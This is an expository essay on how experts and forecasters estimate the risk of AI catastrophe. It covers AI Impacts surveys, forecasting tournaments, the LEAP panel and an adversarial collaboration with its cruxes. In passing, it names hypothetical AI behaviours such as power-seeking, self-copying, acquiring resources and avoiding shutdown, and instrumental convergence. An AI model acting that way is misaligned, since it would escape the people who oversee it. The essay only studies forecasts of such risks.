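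The same surveys show how unstable such answers can be. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

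Researchers would probably still disagree if surveys worded their questions better. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts the same question, which was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability between 60% and 80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that too little is known to give any estimate. Averages usually leave this group out, so a published median can make researchers seem more willing to give a number than they are.

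### Who replies

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not answer any questions. When AI Impacts posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard discussion of the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, from which the question was adapted. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

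AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation as the future of AI progress, not mentioning risk, and offering payment. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few quit at the questions about extinction. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If everyone who left without answering would have answered 0%, including them would reduce that share to about 49% and the median to just below 5%.

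Many more researchers never looked at the survey. AI Impacts' best evidence about them comes from respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they were worried about the subject, so activists probably did not produce the 5% figure.

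Some groups were less likely to reply than others. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers overall, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, which limits the effect on the results. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would lower the overall estimate. A few people declined on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people used it, and two of them had declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

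None of this can establish what the majority who didn't respond think. But among those who did, more than 1,500 people who had recently published at leading venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That refutes the claim that only a handful of eccentrics take the danger seriously, though it doesn't show that half of all AI researchers do.

### What researchers mention unprompted

A survey led by Cian O'Donovan at University College London comes closer to the test needed to address Dietterich's objection. More than 4,000 AI researchers took part and could describe their concerns in their own words. Only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

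AI Impacts considers the UCL survey the weaker of the two. Its response rate was 4%, its organisers chose whom to contact by a process AI Impacts calls opaque, and they apparently excluded about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts has a stake in this comparison, but the low response rate is a real weakness. Even so, a better sample would be unlikely to raise the result from 3% to 50%.

The AI Impacts and UCL results don't necessarily conflict, because AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, while the UCL team asked what comes to mind first. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10%, expect it to be decades away if it happens at all, and be far more troubled by the fake videos already in circulation. That researcher would count as worried in the AI Impacts survey but would not mention extinction in the UCL one.

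AI Impacts' own respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easy to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a similar result from a small Cybernews survey in October 2026. Of the 103 respondents, 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but most expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI and how it affects society.

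The 3% figure is still some reason for caution about the probabilities. A 10% chance that everyone dies would be a greater threat to most researchers than anything else they face, so we might expect more of them to bring it up. Many people do ignore large dangers that seem distant or beyond their control. But some respondents who wrote 10% may have given a number only because they were asked for one, without holding a belief that affects how they think about their work.

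### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

AI researchers often suspect that people who disagree with them about risk are ill-informed. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* considers the opposite possibility, that experts who aren't worried haven't encountered the arguments for concern.

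Field contacted 1,090 experts, and the answers of the 111 who responded formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and they disagreed about how much AI safety matters. This suggests that a person's p(doom) is often part of a broader view of what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will ask who is using it and for what, and may think it's confused to ask what the AI itself wants. But clustering methods often divide people into groups even when their opinions vary smoothly, so the result doesn't prove that experts fall into two separate camps.

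Field also asked people how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Academics and industry researchers therefore leaned slightly towards agreeing, while safety researchers firmly disagreed.

"Industry" here does not mean the leading AI companies. In 2025 interviews with 25 prominent researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at those companies about AI rapidly accelerating its own development.

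Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety, based on questions about ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the claim that systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but this doesn't match the breakdown of answers in the paper, so the exact share is uncertain.

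Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, or roughly 11 people, and they could produce much of this pattern on their own. If 20 of the other 100 respondents knew the term, and those who knew it and those who didn't both averaged 3.4 on the "overstated" scale, familiarity would be unrelated to concern in that group. Adding 11 safety researchers who all knew the term and averaged 1.57 would lower the average among everyone who knew it to about 2.75, while the average among those who didn't would stay at 3.4. Familiarity would then be associated with concern in the full sample, despite making no difference outside the safety field. Testing whether familiarity matters therefore requires comparing informed and uninformed people who don't work on safety.

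Even if familiarity with the arguments correlated with worry among those people, it would not show that learning about the arguments makes anyone worry. Someone unconvinced by the first argument they come across has little reason to read further, so a survey would record them as both unfamiliar and unconcerned.

The much larger AI Impacts survey gives the theory only weak support. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought about it less. If ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, we would expect a large difference. However, someone can think a lot about social impact without knowing the technical arguments, and the survey did not test whether respondents understood them.

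### A survey that lets experts revise their answers

All of these surveys recorded each person's answer once, so respondents who misread a question or forgot an obvious consideration could not correct their answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. They usually remain anonymous so that they can change their minds without embarrassment and don't simply defer to the most famous person in the group.

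The MIT AI Risk Initiative cites a 2026 study of this kind with 272 experts from around the world. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives some of its estimates for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, from different causes:

| Cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI acquiring dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons developed with AI | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
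| An AI arms race | 16.6% |
| Spread of false information | 12.8% |

The experts counted any event with mass casualties or losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are not comparable with p(doom). Hurricane Katrina caused larger losses than that, and someone could accept all five probabilities and still think human extinction almost impossible. The figures also can't be added together, because an arms race could lead to a cyberattack and the same disaster would be counted twice.

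Feedback tends to bring a group's answers closer together, but the convergence doesn't show whether they became more accurate. People may revise an estimate because they have seen a better argument or because they feel uncomfortable being far from the average. If alignment researchers are mistaken about what their colleagues believe, as AE Studio's survey suggests, showing them the real answers would correct that error but wouldn't add any evidence about AI.

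False information was the most widespread worry in the AI Impacts surveys, but in the Delphi figures it is the least likely of these five causes to produce a catastrophe. An expert could consistently give both answers because the questions differed. AI Impacts asked how much concern each scenario deserves, so respondents could weigh likelihood and severity however they liked. The Delphi question fixed the severity and asked only about likelihood.

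## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, as in a Delphi study, people read one another's views and revise their estimates. They also explain their reasoning in writing, and the organisers award prize money for accuracy. A participant who answers 10% when the right answer was 1% will lose out on prize money if they make that mistake often enough, while a survey respondent faces no such penalty.

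Rewards for accuracy work well on questions that are soon answered, such as who will win next year's election. They don't work for extinction by 2100, because participants would have to wait most of a lifetime to be paid, and nobody would be left to collect if extinction happened. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly. They proposed a partial remedy called reciprocal scoring, which rewards the participants who most closely predict what the others will forecast. Organisers can then pay people immediately, although a good score shows only that someone understands the group's opinion.

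### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of these methods on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, recruited 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two counts, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. Only about 30 AI experts answered those questions.

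The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030 and paid cash prizes to participants whose explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

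These were the median forecasts for AI at the end:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament defined extinction as any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. This excluded a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of AI systems, so the experts' 3% isn't comparable with the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which also covered permanent disempowerment. Some forecasters in the tournament argued for low numbers because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI might have little reason to hunt them down. Someone persuaded by this could think alignment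 is very hard and still give extinction a tiny probability.

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. They disagreed far more about how such systems would affect the world. In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger says that AI experts saw a 25% chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Superforecasters put the chance at 2% or 3%.

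A questionnaire after the tournament tested more directly whether expectations about timing explained the gap, by having participants assume that someone builds AGI by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2200 was three times as high, at 3%, while the experts' was only slightly higher, at 7%. Many superforecasters apparently thought that AGI could be dangerous, but that the danger would take much longer to develop.

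Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. The geological record gives some idea of how often such events happen. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from more general beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, which alignment research wouldn't change.

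The two groups had similar priorities despite their different probabilities. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of both. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, and only in the questionnaire after the tournament. If little money already goes to reducing AI risk, a probability of 0.38% can be enough to justify spending the next dollar on it.

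### Why the groups did not converge

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger gives this change little weight, partly because news about AI safety during those months, rather than the superforecasters' arguments, could have reassured the experts. The experts also dropped out much more often (51% versus 19%, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement), and a median can fall without anyone changing their mind if the most worried people leave.

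Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely about the distant future because they could never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

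That pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless until it surpasses people, and extremely dangerous afterwards, would make the same forecasts in good faith. Karger and Rosenberg's team also found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were about the long-range risks. This is harder to explain as a consistent view of AI, and it resembles AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions.

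Participants mostly blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He also said that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users.

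Karger watched some of these arguments make no progress. An expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, though a better format might have produced more agreement. When it later arranged a longer debate on AI alone between 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters, they barely converged either.

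### How much weight the medians deserve

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted concern about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also had to be willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. Surveys of risk researchers have the same self-selection problem, and paying participants for accuracy doesn't remove it.

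Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, seems to favour the lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If understanding other people's views goes with good judgement, these low figures deserve extra weight. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may already have known one another's opinions.

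The tournament project also included the experiment in which members of the public gave drastically lower estimates of extinction risk when shown examples of rare events. In follow-up work, Karger's team removed the rarest examples, and several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant that extinction was "as unlikely as anything you can name", without having a particular probability in mind.

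When Karger described this work in 2024, his team hadn't tried it on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had a view. The superforecasters did give very small probabilities, with a median of one in a million for AI causing human extinction by 2030.

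An outsider who wants a single number still has to decide which group to believe. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but its results depend heavily on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger advises trying both. If a decision about AI would be the same at 0.3% and at 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, but if the decision would change, the person making it should be much less confident.

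Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was unwilling to defer to either group. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to 20–25%, still several times the experts' median. He trusted the participants less after reading McCluskey's account of their arguments. This is reasonable if the arguments were poor, but almost anyone can find a reason to discount experts who disagree with them.

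### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

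Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
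| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are not fully independent because similar advances in language models lay behind them all. Anyone who underestimated those advances would be wrong on all four.

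Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Expecting every technology to advance quickly would have made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen, so the experts' better record on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the field.

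Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group medians did better than individuals but did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. Superforecasters' skill may matter more on other kinds of questions, but the results on these 38 are not evidence that it does.

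The institute also tested whether the most accurate participants held different views about existential risk, and found that they didn't. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks is a good reason to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

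Worried and unworried participants made similar short-range forecasts. Karger compares this with trying to tell a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve. Two people can agree about the next three years but expect completely different things by 2060, and scoring their three-year forecasts will not show who is right about 2060. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. There is little evidence that their skill extends to forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

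Other forecasters with good records are more worried. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Alexander had singled out the forecasting group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus for their accuracy, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this is a very small sample, but it shows that forecasters with strong records don't all have a low p(doom).

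If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which group's forecast was better, because both groups considered survival very likely. Someone who began by thinking the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally likely to be the right probability should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

Some questions that resolve in 2030 could be more revealing. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, someone who initially trusted both groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts' forecast. But the groups disagreed more about whether AGI would be dangerous, and being right about when it arrives is only weak evidence of being right about that.

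People can also learn that they were wrong about AI progress without becoming more worried. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most kept their forecasts. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

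The tournament recorded opinions from before ChatGPT's release. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This definition is close to the tournament's.

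The panel gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
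| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each of these figures assumes a particular scenario, so the overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. If there were only these two scenarios, an expert who held the median views would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4.4% if they thought rapid progress 30% likely, and at 8.4% if they thought it 80% likely.

Even in the rapid scenario, the panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The two groups had different members, and the tournament's experts came disproportionately from effective altruism, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried while AI advanced faster than they had expected.

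The panel's experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and the institute calculated how much of each person's total came from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers apart from AI large risks in their own right. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic, caused by a pathogen designed with AI's help, but only one of them might count it as a risk from AI.

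Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters who think human extinction is very unlikely may still expect AI to do serious damage.

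Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Since the experts gave a 62% probability of one by 2050, this implies a probability of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi study of 272 experts, which also counted losses above $100 billion, put the probability of a disaster from just one cause higher, at 21.5% by 2030. Two panels of experts can thus differ considerably even about moderate disasters in the next few years, though the Delphi study's other threshold, "mass casualties", may not mean 50 deaths.

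A count of deaths also leaves out political disasters. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. If AI made such regimes permanent, the loss could be existential.

In their written explanations, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether early accidents would serve as a warning. Some expected such accidents to lead to protective rules long before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone with that view can consistently give a high probability to a disaster that kills 50 people and a very low one to a disaster that kills 800 million.

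Whether governments would act on such a warning is uncertain. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

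## Experiments in which opponents exchanged arguments

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to test whether more time and better-informed opponents would produce the agreement that the 2022 tournament had not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show they can state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

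### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

The project brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. In the tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

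Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views and tried to find questions that might change either of their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

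| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The debate may not have caused even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which doesn't necessarily count as a catastrophe under the project's definition. Five sceptics became slightly more worried and four slightly less. The project had no comparison group that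 only followed the news, so nobody can tell how much the arguments contributed.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the gap: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different views of the world in general.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides still disagreed because they had engaged poorly with each other's arguments. At the end, all participants were asked for the three best arguments on each side, and each side's summary of its opponents' case largely matched the opponents' own. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong within a few decades, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed much the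 same points when asked for the sceptics' case. The sceptics could explain the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that competition makes developers less careful, and that instrumental convergence might lead AI systems to seek power.

The summaries are good evidence that participants knew the arguments, but someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. The organisers themselves judged how well the summaries matched and didn't ask participants whether they felt understood. Some people in both groups said the other side had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong. Only the sceptics had additional reading and sessions with experts, so the project was a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of the reverse.

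How the organisers chose participants may matter more. The sceptics had spent months in a tournament that exposed them to arguments for AI risk, and their risk estimates had stayed below 1%, so the group excluded anyone those arguments had persuaded. The concerned group came largely from organisations and social circles that had taken AI risk seriously for years. Both groups should be harder to persuade than undecided people.

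Scholars in other fields don't change their minds easily in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the participants surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Many of them kept their original theory but came to a more detailed view of the problem.

### How to measure what would change someone's mind

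If the two groups disagree about AI risk because they expect different things to happen by 2030, events should bring their views closer together. To test this, participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, and more careful forecasts on four.

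Rosenberg and colleagues rated each crux by its value of information, or how far a person should expect the answer to move their estimate of the risk. This depends on how much the answer could change the estimate and how uncertain the person is about the answer. A sceptic might raise their estimate tenfold if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but if they are almost sure this won't happen, they should expect the answer to change their estimate very little.

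One of the study's examples is a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They find a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average back to the original one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The participant's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the current estimate, because the participant already knows how each answer would affect them. If the average were 20% and the current estimate were higher, the participant would expect to become less worried and should lower their estimate now. A person can expect to change their mind, but they can't consistently expect to move in a particular direction on average. In this example, the estimate has a 20%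 chance of moving by 18.8 points in one direction and an 80% chance of moving by 4.7 in the other, so the average size of the move is about 7.5 points.

The study uses a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, since a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Its published values match entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), here with logarithms to base 10. The participant's uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. It would be 0.101 if the crux happened and 0.264 if it didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.232. Learning whether the crux happens would therefore reduce the participant's uncertainty by about 0.013 on average, roughly 5% of the 0.244 that learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove.

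Most concerned participants had no crux much more informative than this one. For the median concerned participant, the most informative single question was worth 5.3% of the oracle's answer, and for the median sceptic it was worth 9.5%. But the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because a greater chance of reaching such an estimate would already imply a current risk of more than 0.1%. Small expected changes therefore result partly from starting with a very low estimate.

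### The cruxes that participants found

One of the four careful forecasts was about whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The table shows the median forecasts for this question and six others. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't average out exactly, as one person's would.

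| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these capabilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers go to war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
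| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

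A theoretical solution to alignment would bring the groups closer together by removing most of the concerned group's worry, but it wouldn't affect the median sceptic at all. Many sceptics doubted that an AI would seek power, or that it could kill everyone if it did, so they were more interested in lethal technologies and in real cases of AI systems causing harm. The concerned participants would choose the experts who decide whether the solution counts, so some of the difference may also come from how much each group trusts those experts.

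Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already agreed with would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. That is sensible, but it makes these cruxes less useful for explaining the disagreement, because they show whom each group trusts but not what would persuade those people.

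Some popular subjects of debate had no value of information for the median person in either group. These included faster economic growth, a US law requiring companies to test AI systems before deployment, and whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems showing instrumental convergence. The concerned group thought such publications 65% likely, but one member said instrumental convergence wouldn't be very difficult to demonstrate, so the examples would hardly change their view. Another said the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration.

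### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The METR question did most to bring the two groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic and one concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. At first their estimates were 22.7 points apart:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% |
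| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If METR finds the capabilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view barely changes. If it doesn't, the gap falls to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR finds them, and calculate that the gap should shrink by 1.2 points, or about 5%. The 5% comes from their logarithmic measure. Weighting the two gaps directly, using the table's rounded figures, gives a reduction closer to 1.0 point.

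All of this convergence comes from the pair's disagreement over how likely the METR finding is. By Yael's own probabilities, the crux would not change Yael's estimate on average, for the reason explained above. The gap narrows on average only because the combined forecast of 22% is lower than Yael's 31.5%, which makes the reassuring answer more likely than Yael thinks. If Yael's forecast is right, we should expect almost no convergence.

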